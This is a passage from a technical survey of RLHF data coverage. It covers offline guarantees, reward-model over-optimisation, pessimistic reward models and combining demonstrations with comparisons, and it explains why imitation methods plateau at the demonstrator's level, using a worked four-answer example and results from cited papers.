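An *offline guarantee* is a theorem about how good a policy one can obtain from a fixed dataset, with no further judgments. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove one for a very simple procedure. They choose the reward function that best fits $m$ comparisons, then compute the exact solution of the drift-penalised objective for it. They assume that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, that true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the true reward function is one of $N$ candidates. With $\eta = 1/\beta$, the resulting policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best value of the penalised objective, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

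$$m \ge \frac{6\,\eta\, e^{2\eta+1}\, C \log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Their $C$ compares the reference policy with the dataset, and it is a ratio for pairs of answers, because each comparison contains two. The proof has four main steps:

1. A policy that is optimal for a slightly wrong reward loses at most an amount proportional to $\eta$ times the average squared error in the reward. The average is over the answers of another policy that solves the penalised objective for some reward.
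2. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, any such policy gives each answer a probability within a factor of $e^{\eta}$ of the reference policy's. The error averaged over the reference policy's answers can therefore stand in for the one in step 1, at the cost of an exponential factor.
3. The average over the reference policy's answers is at most $C$ times the average over the dataset.
4. On the dataset itself, the error of the best-fitting candidate shrinks in proportion to $\log(N/\delta)/m$.

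Coverage enters at step 3. The theorem requires ten times as many comparisons if $C$ is ten times larger, and it guarantees nothing if $C$ is infinite. Wu and colleagues compute $\mu$ from the answers in the dataset, so a single missing answer makes $C$ infinite. In the four-answer example, this happens in at least two-thirds of datasets.

A more forgiving reading takes $\mu$ to be the distribution that the answers came from. For on-policy samples $C$ is then 1, however rare *c* is. This favourable value is possible because, again, *c* has so little effect on the penalised objective. With $\beta = 0.5$, a learner that gave *c* a reward of 0 instead of 2 would lose only about 0.002 of a possible 1.19 on that objective, so a policy that never discovers *c* is nearly optimal by this standard.

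Weakening the penalty makes rare answers matter more, but the theorem then requires far more data. With a million candidate reward functions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$, $C = 1$ and $\eta = 1$, about 20,000 comparisons are enough, but the best policy can raise an answer's probability by a factor of at most 2.7. Raising $\eta$ to 5 increases that limit to 148 and the number of comparisons the theorem requires to about 300 million.

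Huang and colleagues restate a different guarantee, which limits how far the learned policy can fall short of any competitor. The limit on the shortfall grows in proportion to the competitor's average ratio and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. In the table, the human writer's average ratio is 13 times that of the best penalised policy, so guaranteeing the same limit against the writer takes about 170 times as many comparisons.

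When the ratio is large enough, the theorem's upper bound on the shortfall exceeds the whole range of the reward, so the theorem rules out no result. This doesn't prove failure, because these bounds can be very loose. Huang and colleagues also prove that, under a drift penalty, policies with values closer to the best cover the best policy better, which supports collecting new comparisons as the policy improves. For the starting policy in the four-answer example, their bound allows an average ratio of about 280,000, but the true value is 28.

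### Covering every answer, or only those near the starting policy

How much coverage developers need also depends on how they use the comparisons. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, distinguish *global coverage*, in which the data cover every possible policy, from *partial coverage*, in which the data cover only policies within some KL divergence of the starting policy. They prove that direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs global coverage, while partial coverage is enough for a reward model followed by reinforcement learning.

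Their counterexample has three answers, but the starting policy produces only two of them. DPO trains only on the answers in the dataset, which doesn't include the third. If it fits the rewards of the two known answers almost perfectly but slightly too low, their probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder goes to the third answer, about which there is no evidence. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the policy during training, so the drift penalty applies to whatever the policy produces. This limits how far the policy can drift, as long as the reward model's scores are bounded.

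A real language model gives every answer some probability, so it technically always has global coverage. But the coefficient is huge, and can easily exceed a billion for a policy that always gives one exact 200-token text. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficient for partial coverage can also be exponentially large, because a limit on KL divergence still lets the probability of a single answer rise enormously.

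They also added a drift penalty to DPO, computed on fresh samples that nobody had judged. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the policy drifted less. The extra samples contained no information about which answers people prefer. Some of the harm from poor coverage therefore comes from the policy drifting toward answers the comparisons don't cover, and developers can reduce that harm without learning anything about those answers.

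### How a guess becomes over-optimisation

Reinforcement learning samples many more answers than judges see, including some that are missing from the comparisons. If the reward model happens to score one of these highly, training makes it more common.

Suppose the policy has a fifth kind of answer, *e*, which it gives once in 10,000 draws. Its true reward is −2, perhaps because it is confident and wrong. The 400 samples contain no *e* 96% of the time, and the reward model guesses a reward of 5. Even if the model is exactly right about the other four answers, the exact solution of the penalised objective behaves as follows:

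| Drift penalty $\beta$ | Share of *e* | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01% | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.8% | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 2.86 | 1.68 |
| 0.25 | 94% | 4.87 | −1.68 |

At first the true reward rises along with the learned one, because training also favours *d*. As the penalty weakens, the policy comes to produce mostly *e*, and the true reward collapses. An error in the other direction would do little harm, because if the reward model had assigned −5 to *e*, the policy would have avoided it.

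This can happen even when the guesses aren't too high on average. If 100 unseen kinds of answer are all equally mediocre, and the errors in the guesses are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest guess will be about 2.5 too high on average, and training will favour that kind of answer.

*From Approximation to Emergence* describes the same process as a shift in distribution, in which harder optimisation leads the policy to produce answers unlike those that judges labelled. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reports an example in which an agent learned Atari games from a frozen reward model. The score from the reward model kept rising while the real game score plummeted. For language models, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who used a stronger reward model in place of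 human judgment and found that optimising a weaker one eventually lowered the stronger one's scores. Collecting new comparisons from the updated policy reduces the problem, but *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that the gains level off after about three rounds and the problem never disappears completely.

### Assuming the worst about unseen answers

A *pessimistic* reward model gives an answer a low score unless the comparisons support a higher one. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train one using *best-of-N*, which draws N answers from a policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. They start with an ordinary reward model, find the best-of-N answers under its current scores, and lower those answers' scores relative to those of a reference policy's answers, while requiring the model to keep predicting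 the judges' choices. They repeat this as the best-of-N answers change. The training lowers unsupported high scores but tends to preserve those the comparisons support.

They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using policies and reward models with a billion parameters. A larger language model compared each summary with one that a person had written. With reinforcement learning, the results were:

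| Reward model | Drift penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the drift penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model collapsed, while the one trained on the pessimistic model scored 40.8% despite drifting a long way. The ordinary model with a penalty scored 40.2%, so on this task pessimism replaced the penalty without improving much on it. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, the pessimistic method scored 98.3% and the ordinary model with a penalty scored 91.8%.

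Pessimism also helped when Xu and colleagues used best-of-N to produce the final summaries. With N between 16 and 128, the pessimistic model had win rates of 37% to 39%, compared with 28% to 34% for the ordinary one. The ordinary model did not collapse here, and its win rate was highest at N = 128. Best-of-N can raise an answer's probability by a factor of at most N, so it can exploit a bad estimate much less than unpenalised reinforcement learning can.

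Wu and colleagues study the same trade-off. They prove that a drift penalty makes the pessimistic estimates used in earlier theoretical methods unnecessary, but their bound includes the exponential factor as a result. A drift penalty keeps the policy near familiar answers, and pessimism lowers the scores of unfamiliar ones, so using either may make the other unnecessary.

Neither of them reveals whether an unseen answer is good. If the 200 comparisons include no *c* and no *e*, a pessimistic reward model gives both a low score, although the true reward of *c* is 2 and that of *e* is −2. The low scores prevent the collapse caused by *e* but make *c* even rarer. Pessimism can also penalize good answers that judges have seen only a few times. In the four-answer example, the comparisons estimate *d*'s reward at 2.3 with a standard error of 1.1, and *b*'s at 1.0 with a standard error of 0.25.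 A learner that subtracts two standard errors from each estimate scores *d* at 0.1 and *b* at 0.5, so it prefers *b* to *d*, the best answer.

Xu and colleagues' theorem has the same limit. It guarantees performance close to that of any best-of-N policy that the dataset covers, but the guarantee doesn't extend to better policies outside that coverage. Learning that *c* is good requires evidence about *c*, such as a demonstration.

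### When a reward model can score answers it has never seen

All of this arithmetic treats *c* as unrelated to the other answers. If a reward model could score only the exact texts in its comparisons, it wouldn't work, because almost every answer it scores during policy training is new. The important question is how unfamiliar an answer can be before its score becomes unreliable.

Song and colleagues show in a simulation that a reward can generalize correctly to an answer nobody has judged. They described each of 100 answers by 16 features and made the reward a weighted sum of them. They generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 answers, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and reinforcement learning still raised the probability of the best answer, because the 50 answers varied enough to reveal all 16 weights. When they repeated the experiment for DPO with answers that shared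 no features, training raised the average probability of the unseen answers regardless of their quality.

Whether comparisons can reveal the reward of *c* therefore depends on what makes *c* good. If *c* is just clearer and more accurate than *a* and *b*, and the judged answers varied in clarity and accuracy, the reward model might score *c* well without any example of it. But if *c* is good because it contains a valid proof, and no sampled answer contained one, the comparisons contain no information about how much judges value a valid proof.

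Tests of real reward models usually measure accuracy, the share of new pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. Guessing at random gives 50%. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained nine reward models, using three language models and three datasets. Accuracy was 71% to 83% on new pairs from the same dataset and averaged 62% to 69% on other datasets. The prompts also changed between datasets, and people labelled some datasets while GPT-4 labelled others, so the drops aren't due to unfamiliar answers alone.

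One of their results is much more encouraging. UltraFeedback is a large dataset in which GPT-4 ranks answers from several language models, and Chatbot Arena is a smaller one in which people choose between two models' answers. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback matched people's choices on 74.4% of the Arena pairs, and the same model trained on Arena instead matched 74.1%. On a third dataset, of human-labelled conversations with Claude, the UltraFeedback model was right only 58% of the time.

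Lin and colleagues also ran a test that kept the prompts the same and changed only the source of the answers. They trained on UltraFeedback and tested on answers from Llama 3, labelled by GPT-4. A separate reward model again did better than the reward implicit in a DPO-trained policy, as it did on most of the other datasets. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a cruder test, in which replacing some words of the answers at random reduced accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%. This makes the answers unfamiliar by garbling them, so the result is a poor guide to accuracy on answers that are unfamiliar because they are better.

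The design of the reward model can matter as much as the data. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) tested models that check translations of ordinary language into formal logic, measuring how often they scored a correct translation above an incorrect one. A conventional reward model, which outputs a single number, scored 0.76 on familiar material and 0.51 to 0.58 on six unfamiliar styles, which is close to guessing. A generative model trained for the same job scored 0.96 on familiar material and 0.64 to 0.96 on the unfamiliar styles. The incorrect translations were made by altering correct ones, so the test doesn't show how either model would judge the answers of another language model.

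Even good accuracy on unfamiliar answers offers only limited reassurance. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmark pairs can be misleading because, in training, the reward model scores the current policy's own answers. Accuracy also averages over all pairs, whereas training pushes the policy toward the highest-scoring answers. In the example with *e*, the policy would still collapse under a reward model that ranks *a* to *d* perfectly, even though that model would be right on almost every pair sampled from the starting policy.

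There is also a reason to expect the guesses to be too low for rare answers in particular. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) tested LLaMA reward models on 69 changes of distribution and found that they generalised remarkably well across the most extreme ones. Part of the explanation was that the models typically gave higher scores to low-perplexity text, meaning text to which a language model assigns high probability. This works well when good answers are also likely, but *c* is a good answer to which the policy assigns low probability, so the same tendency would tend to lower its score.

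## How demonstrations supply answers the policy does not sample

A demonstration adds the missing answer *c* to the data, however unlikely the policy is to produce it. Developers can then fine-tune the policy on the demonstration, so that later samples, and the comparisons between them, include more similar answers. They can also pair it with an answer sampled from the policy, and either label the demonstration as better automatically or have a rater choose between the two.

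Any of these will show that *c* is better than *a*. Ranking *c* against *d* is harder, because *d* is better than anything the writer can produce.

### Fine-tuning, automatic labels and rated pairs

Suppose fine-tuning moves the policy halfway towards the writer, so that it gives *a* 40% of the time, *b* 29%, *c* 30% and *d* 1%. Out of 200 comparisons, the expected number that pair *c* with another kind of answer rises from 0.4 to 84, which is enough to rank *c* against *a* and *b*. But *d* has fallen from 2% of samples to 1% because nobody demonstrated it, and only about one of the 200 comparisons pairs *c* with *d*. If fine-tuning copied the writer exactly, the policy would never produce *d*, so *d* could not be ranked however many comparisons were collected.

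Automatic labels get the order wrong. One answer beats another whenever the writer gives the first and the policy gives the second. If $w$ is the writer's distribution, the Bradley–Terry reward that best fits unlimited pairs of this kind is

$$r(x,y) = \ln \frac{w(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} + \text{constant}$$

This reward measures how much more often the writer gives an answer than the policy does. With *a* set at 0, *b* scores 2.0, *c* scores 8.3 and *d* scores minus infinity. The score for *c* is far too high because the policy rarely gives *c*, and *d* comes last because the writer never gives it. Adding the 200 judged comparisons from earlier does not correct the order, because *c* keeps winning automatic comparisons and almost never loses one.

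A rater who compares *c* with *d* picks *d* 73% of the time, so after 20 such judgments there is a 98% chance that most of them favour *d*. But if developers pair random demonstrations with random samples, only 1.2% of the pairs compare *c* with *d*. They can raise that share by using the existing reward model, which was trained on the 200 original comparisons and scores *d* above *a* and *b*. If they draw 100 answers and keep the one with the highest score, it is *d* 87% of the time, and about half of the pairs then compare *c* with *d*.

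The table shows roughly how many comparisons developers need to estimate the reward gap between *c* and *d* with a standard error of 0.5.

| Use of the demonstrations | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| None | 15,000 |
| Fine-tune the policy halfway towards the writer | 1,900 |
| Fine-tune until the policy matches the writer | No number is enough |
| Label demonstrations as better automatically | No number is enough |
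| Rate random demonstrations against random samples | 1,300 |
| Rate random demonstrations against the best of 100 samples | 40 |

In this example, only rated pairs settle the question at a reasonable price, and only if developers choose the sampled answer carefully.

A rated pair of this kind, called a *linking comparison*, connects answers that would otherwise appear in separate parts of the data, so that their rewards are on the same scale. Developers could also link *c* and *d* indirectly by comparing both with *b*, but the same precision would take about 115 comparisons instead of 20, and about 240 if they used *a*. Judges pick *d* over *a* 95% of the time, so each judgment gives little evidence about the size of the gap.

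### Nine Atari games

The most detailed experiment on combining demonstrations with comparisons is in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play nine video games without access to the score. A judge compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and a reward model learned from the choices. In most runs the judge was a program that preferred the clip with the higher game score. An expert game tester demonstrated three to nine episodes of each game.

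The experiment had four setups:

- **Imitation:** the agent learned from the demonstrations alone.
- **Comparisons:** the agent learned from a reward model with no demonstrations.
- **Both:** the agent first imitated the demonstrations, then trained on the reward model while continuing to imitate.
- **Both, with automatic labels:** the researchers also paired each clip from the first batch of comparisons with a random clip from the demonstrations, and labelled the demonstration as better.

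The full schedule had 6,800 judged comparisons, 500 at the start and 6,300 during training. The initial 500 pairs produced another 1,000 automatic labels. Reduced schedules had half, a quarter or a sixth as many comparisons.

With comparisons alone, agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where points are rare. If an agent hasn't found any points, neither clip in a typical pair contains any, so the judge has no reason to prefer one. On Hero, more comparisons helped only if the agent also had demonstrations. On Q\*bert, agents with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than agents with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. A smaller set of runs used human judges, who tried to make up for the lack of good clips by rewarding promising exploration, but this left the agents stuck repeating pointless behaviour.

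Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. The demonstrations for a game took between 12 and 84 minutes to play, while 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours at Ibarz and colleagues' rate of 750 judgments an hour. For text, a demonstration usually takes longer than a comparison, so the saving may be smaller.

A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, improved performance significantly, and half of them did about as well as the full set. This suggests the demonstrations mainly helped the agent find rewarding parts of the game. The agent still fell short of the expert on the hardest games. On Montezuma's Revenge, it scored about 3,000 even with automatic labels and the full schedule, while the expert averaged about 33,000.

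Automatic labels improved results on Montezuma's Revenge, Hero and Private Eye. On Private Eye, adding comparisons to imitation made the agent much worse unless it also had the automatic labels. The labels made no significant difference on most other games, but they hurt results on Breakout, where the expert never used the best strategy of tunneling through the wall and bouncing the ball behind it.

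In the racing game Enduro, a weak demonstrator lowered the agent's score. The demonstrator averaged 641 points. An agent trained on the full schedule of comparisons scored about 1,600, but one that also used demonstrations and automatic labels scored about 1,200. Gradually removing the imitation term during training improved the result on Enduro but reduced scores on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still needed the demonstrations.

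By the paper's headline count, the combined method beat imitation in seven of the nine games. It was superhuman in two, Pong and Enduro, but agents trained on comparisons alone also surpassed the expert in both, so demonstrations can't explain the superhuman results. The expert was also easy to beat in Pong, averaging −8 with a best score of 0.

Ibarz and colleagues note that comparing a clip with a reward of 10 to one with a reward of 11 produces the same label as comparing it to one with a reward of 100. The reward model can learn the difference only if it happens to see pairs that link the two through intermediate rewards. They also had the judge compare pairs of clips that both came from demonstrations, and performance did not change, possibly because such pairs do not connect the demonstrations to anything the agent does.

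### Ranking demonstrations above everything the agent does

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, take automatic labels further. Their method, LEOPARD, treats a demonstration as a choice over everything the agent has produced. In the notation used for text, with $\mathcal{A}$ as the set of the agent's answers, the probability of the demonstration is

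$$P(y_D \mid r) = \frac{e^{\lambda r(x,y_D)}}{e^{\lambda r(x,y_D)} + \sum_{y' \in \mathcal{A}} e^{\lambda r(x,y')}}$$

This is the demonstration formula of Jeon and colleagues, except that the sum covers only answers the agent has given, which makes it computable. The set $\mathcal{A}$ grows during training, so the method assumes that each demonstration is better than all of the agent's current and future behaviour. LEOPARD fits this formula together with the usual one for comparisons. It can also use examples of bad behaviour and rankings among the demonstrations.

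The researchers prove that if the total loss is below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the learned reward agrees with every ranking in the data. This is useful if the rankings are correct, but in the four-answer example a loss this low guarantees that *c* scores above any *d* the policy has sampled, which is the wrong order.

The experiments tested LEOPARD in four simulated environments, with 16 random seeds for each condition. The mixed condition used half the number of comparisons and half the number of demonstrations that gave moderately good results when used alone. The table shows the average true reward, with standard errors.

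| Environment | Comparisons only | Demonstrations only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (a running robot) | 4,960 ± 574 | 5,020 ± 555 | 5,650 ± 386 |
| Cliff Walking (a grid with a hazard) | −252 ± 2 | 580 ± 199 | 670 ± 116 |
| Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) | −163 ± 20 | −34 ± 26 | −140 ± 50 |
| Ant (a four-legged robot) | 1,510 ± 491 | 3,000 ± 390 | 2,630 ± 322 |

No mix was best in every environment. Replacing half of the comparisons with demonstrations helped greatly on Cliff Walking and probably helped on Ant. Replacing half of the demonstrations with comparisons didn't clearly help in any environment, since the gains on Half Cheetah and Cliff Walking are smaller than their uncertainty. Combining good and bad demonstrations gave the best score on Cliff Walking, 883, but adding bad demonstrations lowered the scores on Half Cheetah and Ant. The Cliff Walking averages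 in the table leave out three of the 16 demonstration-only runs and two of the 16 half-and-half runs because the agent fell off the cliff so often.

LEOPARD did much better than a pipeline that learns from demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. The best version of that pipeline scored 1,540 on Half Cheetah. But LEOPARD also received a ranking of the demonstrations, which the pipeline could not use, so the encoding may not account for the whole difference.

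All of the feedback came from programs. The demonstrations came from agents that the researchers had trained on the true reward, so the assumption that the demonstrations were better than the learner's behaviour was probably close to true. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when the learner outperforms its demonstrator. The researchers also did not test LEOPARD on language models, although they expect that applying it to them would be straightforward.

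### Demonstrations and edits in language-model training

Automatic labels can teach a language model's reward model something about quality. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a reward model without judged comparisons. They look for the reward whose best penalised policy gives the demonstrations the highest probability. In practice, they alternate between raising the scores of demonstrations relative to the policy's current answers and training the policy on the new scores. For the four answers, the exact solution is again the log of the ratio of the writer's probability to the starting policy's, so it also ranks *d* last.

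They tried this on models with one billion and seven billion parameters. The method compared favourably with supervised fine-tuning and with SPIN, which pairs demonstrations with the model's own answers but trains the policy directly, without a separate reward model. In a related experiment, Zeng, Viano and colleagues found that a reward model trained this way did better on RewardBench, a public reward-model test, than either the model they started from or one trained with SPIN. The alternatives did not use judged comparisons either, so the results do not show that automatic labels can replace judged comparisons.

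An edit gives better evidence than an automatic label because the editor has seen the sampled answer. Someone who sees *a* might rewrite it as *c*, while someone who sees *d* would presumably leave it alone. Leaving *d* unedited is evidence that it is at least as good as what the editor could have written. Fine-tuning on the final texts keeps this evidence, but turning edits into comparisons loses it because neither of two identical answers can be preferred.

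Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compared these two uses of the same edits. A language model played the part of users with hidden preferences about the style of summaries and emails. "Strong" users corrected everything they disliked, while "weak" users corrected only some of it. The researchers then measured how much editing the trained policy's answers needed, as a fraction of their length, so lower is better:

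| Training on the edits | Summaries, strong users | Summaries, weak users | Emails, strong users | Emails, weak users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Fine-tuning on the edited summaries worked much better when users corrected everything. A partly corrected text is better than the original but still a poor example to imitate. Combining the losses helped a great deal on summaries but not on emails. Every method used the same edits, so the combined loss's gain cannot have come from extra information about what users wanted. Unstable training may also explain some of the gap, because the DPO and combined policies tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim their answers.

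Their theory assumes that a user has some chance of turning any answer into the best possible one. The writer in the four-answer example does not meet this condition because they can never produce *d*.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) tested whether revised answers make better comparisons than ordinary samples. Annotators marked passages they liked or disliked in 277 answers from an eight-billion-parameter model, and the same model rewrote the disliked passages. Marking passages added only 9% to the time annotators took to compare two answers. The researchers then trained several versions of the model and had people compare the results. They summarised these comparisons as Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a higher rating means more wins.

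The model trained on ordinary comparisons between two samples had a rating of 1,465. The model trained on comparisons between each original answer and its full rewrite had a rating of 1,612, which implies that it would beat the first model about 70% of the time. Fine-tuning on the rewrites as demonstrations had almost no effect, with a rating of 1,377 compared with 1,383 for the untrained model. The rewrites were useful mainly when the training data also included the original answers.

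This is encouraging evidence for comparisons that include answers the policy did not sample, but it comes from a test with only 40 prompts and wide margins of error. The test was also not entirely fair, because the model trained on rewrites had first been fine-tuned on them, while the model trained on ordinary comparisons had not. Nobody checked that every rewrite was an improvement. The model also wrote the rewrites itself, so the study does not show how well human-written answers would work.

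*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) uses a dataset of 1,282 AI-written paragraphs, each with a human expert's edited version and quality scores before and after the edit. Reward models trained on 1,000 of these pairs reached up to 74% accuracy on a benchmark of 4,729 judgments of writing quality. Leading language models without this training did little better than chance. They were especially poor at comparing human writing with AI writing, where they tended to prefer the AI's.

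### Learning to recognise the writer

With automatic labels, the writer's answer always wins over the policy's. A reward model can therefore predict the labels perfectly by recognising the writer's style, without learning anything about quality. In simulations by Brown, Ek and Mullins, the demonstrations were so unlike the agent's behaviour that the reward model could tell the two apart much more easily than it could learn the comparisons.

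Text contains many clues to its author. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite research in which characteristic vocabulary was the clearest sign of AI writing, followed by formulaic structure, and paraphrasing did not remove every sign. Reward models pick up such features from their training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested this with pairs of answers that isolated one superficial feature at a time. It found that the models' preferences conflicted with those of most human judges in 39.4% of cases, and that the features were unevenly distributed between chosen and rejected answers in the training data of widely used reward models.

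That study did not specifically examine human demonstrations, so it shows that the risk is plausible but not how large it is. One way to check is to test the reward model on pairs whose answers have the same kind of author. Chakrabarty and colleagues did something similar by using their reward model to choose between AI-generated revisions. Experts agreed with its preferences 66% of the time, and 72% of the time when the scores differed by more than one point. Recognising human authors would not have helped the model here, so the edits had taught it at least something about quality.

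### What one good example leaves open

If *c* contains a valid proof and *a* contains no proof, a rater's choice of *c* shows that the whole answer is better, but not whether the proof, the length or the clearer explanation made the difference. It also does not show how a valid proof compares with one that has a subtle mistake. The reward model must distinguish these two kinds of proof, because a policy learning to write proofs will produce many flawed ones first.

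Brown, Ek and Mullins describe a similar problem with three behaviours, *A*, *B* and *C*, in increasing order of quality. If the agent has to pass through *B* to learn *C*, but the reward model scores *B* below *A*, the agent will stay at *A* even though the reward model correctly scores *C* highest.

Current reward models may be poor at ranking such near misses. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested them on 1,800 pairs of creative writing, with both texts about the same length and free of grammatical and factual errors. Standard reward models chose the human-preferred text only 52.7% of the time. A pair made of a demonstration and a weak sample is usually much easier to rank, so a reward model can do well on such pairs without learning finer distinctions.

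CH-Wang and colleagues trained on each step of their rewrites as a separate comparison, which should help to show which changes matter. Each step changed one passage that an annotator disliked. The rating rose from 1,612 to 1,634, but the gain was not statistically significant. The researchers acknowledge that an intermediate version could be worse than the original if it mixes styles or aims.

### When the policy overtakes the writer

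Automatic labels also become less accurate as the policy improves. In the four-answer example, the writer's answer is better than the original policy's in 80% of random pairs, worse in 5%, and of the same kind in the other 15%. If developers train the policy on the true rewards with a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.5$, it gives *d* 74% of the time. The writer's answer is then worse in 76% of pairs, but the automatic labels still mark it as better in every pair.

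Ibarz and colleagues limited this problem by labelling only clips from the start of training, when the agent was weakest, as worse than the demonstrations. The labels still hurt performance on Breakout. LEOPARD, by contrast, also compares the demonstrations with everything the agent does later.

Developers can find out when the labels are no longer reliable by asking raters to judge a small share of the automatic pairs. In the example, raters would prefer the sampled answer about 27% of the time with the original policy and 68% of the time with the trained policy. Fifty judgments would usually be enough to tell the two policies apart.

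## Why imitation tends to stop at the demonstrator's level

Like automatic labels, most methods that learn from demonstrations alone reward the policy for resembling the people who wrote the demonstrations. Training therefore stops improving the policy once it matches those writers, and it degrades a policy that is already better than they are.

### The lowest possible loss

If $w$ is the distribution of the writers' answers, the average loss in supervised fine-tuning splits into two parts:

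$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim w}\big[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = H(w) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(w \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

The entropy $H(w)$ measures how varied the writers' answers are, and training the policy cannot change it. The KL divergence is zero when the policy matches the writers and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the policy behaves exactly like the writers, as Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Rewarding PPO*.

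In the four-answer example, the loss starts at 4.56 and can fall to 0.90. By then the average true reward has risen from 0.34 to 1.5, the writer's own average. A policy that gave *d* half the time and otherwise copied the writer would have an average reward of 2.25, but its loss would be 1.59, so further fine-tuning would lower its reward toward 1.5.

In practice, fine-tuning rarely reaches this optimum, because data is limited and a small model can't reproduce everything a better writer does. A fine-tuned policy is often worse than its demonstrators, so it can improve without surpassing them.

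### Scoring answers by their source

*Adversarial imitation* trains a scorer and a policy in alternation. The scorer learns to give demonstrations higher scores than the policy's own samples, and the policy learns to score well. The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from 2016. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, write such methods in a common form:

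$$\max_r \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim w}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \psi(r)$$

The term $\psi(r)$ restricts the scores, and the choice of $\psi$ determines how the method measures the distance it minimises between the writers' distribution and the policy's. GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and other methods minimise the total variation distance or a form of chi-squared divergence. All of these are zero only when the two distributions match, so the methods have the same optimum as supervised fine-tuning.

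For one chi-squared version, Li and colleagues derive the best scorer exactly:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{k} \cdot \frac{w(y \mid x) - \pi(y \mid x)}{w(y \mid x) + \pi(y \mid x)}$$

The constant $k$ sets the size of the scores. Like the reward fitted to automatic labels, they depend only on how often the writer and the policy give each answer. With $k = 1$, the four answers get these scores:

| Answer | True reward | Score with the original policy | Score with a policy that gives *d* 74% of the time |
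|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | −0.75 | 0.22 |
| *b* | 1 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| *c* | 2 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| *d* | 3 | −1 | −1 |

With the original policy, the scores are useful for everything except *d*. As the policy becomes more like the writer, the scores for *a*, *b* and *c* shrink to zero and the training signal disappears.

The last column uses the earlier policy trained on the true rewards. That policy's average reward is 2.42, well above the writer's 1.5. The scorer still gives *d* the lowest possible score, and it gives *a*, the worst answer, a positive score because this policy produces *a* less often than the writer does. Training on these scores would bring the average back down to 1.5.

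### Self-play fine-tuning

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) trains the policy directly on automatic labels, with no separate scorer. Each round uses new answers from the current policy and a loss like that of DPO. The exact solution for one round is

$$\pi_{k+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_k(y \mid x)^{1 - 1/\beta}\; w(y \mid x)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ controls how far the policy moves in a round. For $\beta \ge 1$, Li and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the KL divergence from the writers to the policy by at most $1 - 1/\beta$, so the policy converges on the writers' distribution. With $\beta = 2$, the four-answer example goes as follows:

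| Round | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 28% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.34 |
| 1 | 46% | 50% | 4% | 0% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 28% | 51% | 21% | 0% | 0.93 |
| 3 | 18% | 43% | 39% | 0% | 1.20 |
| 4 | 14% | 37% | 49% | 0% | 1.36 |
| Limit | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0% | 1.50 |

The best answer disappears in the first round, because the writer never gives it and it therefore never wins a pair.

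Li and colleagues conclude that self-play cannot improve a model indefinitely because whatever it imitates sets a "capacity ceiling". To support this, they ran six rounds of their own chi-squared variant, SPIF, on a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its average score on four benchmarks rose at first, then levelled off after the third round. A ceiling would produce this plateau, but so could reusing the same 50,000 prompts. The benchmarks also don't measure how good the demonstrators were, so the plateau could be above or below their level.

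A comparison of SPIN with ordinary fine-tuning is better evidence that the two have the same target. Averaging the four benchmark scores for each of three models gives:

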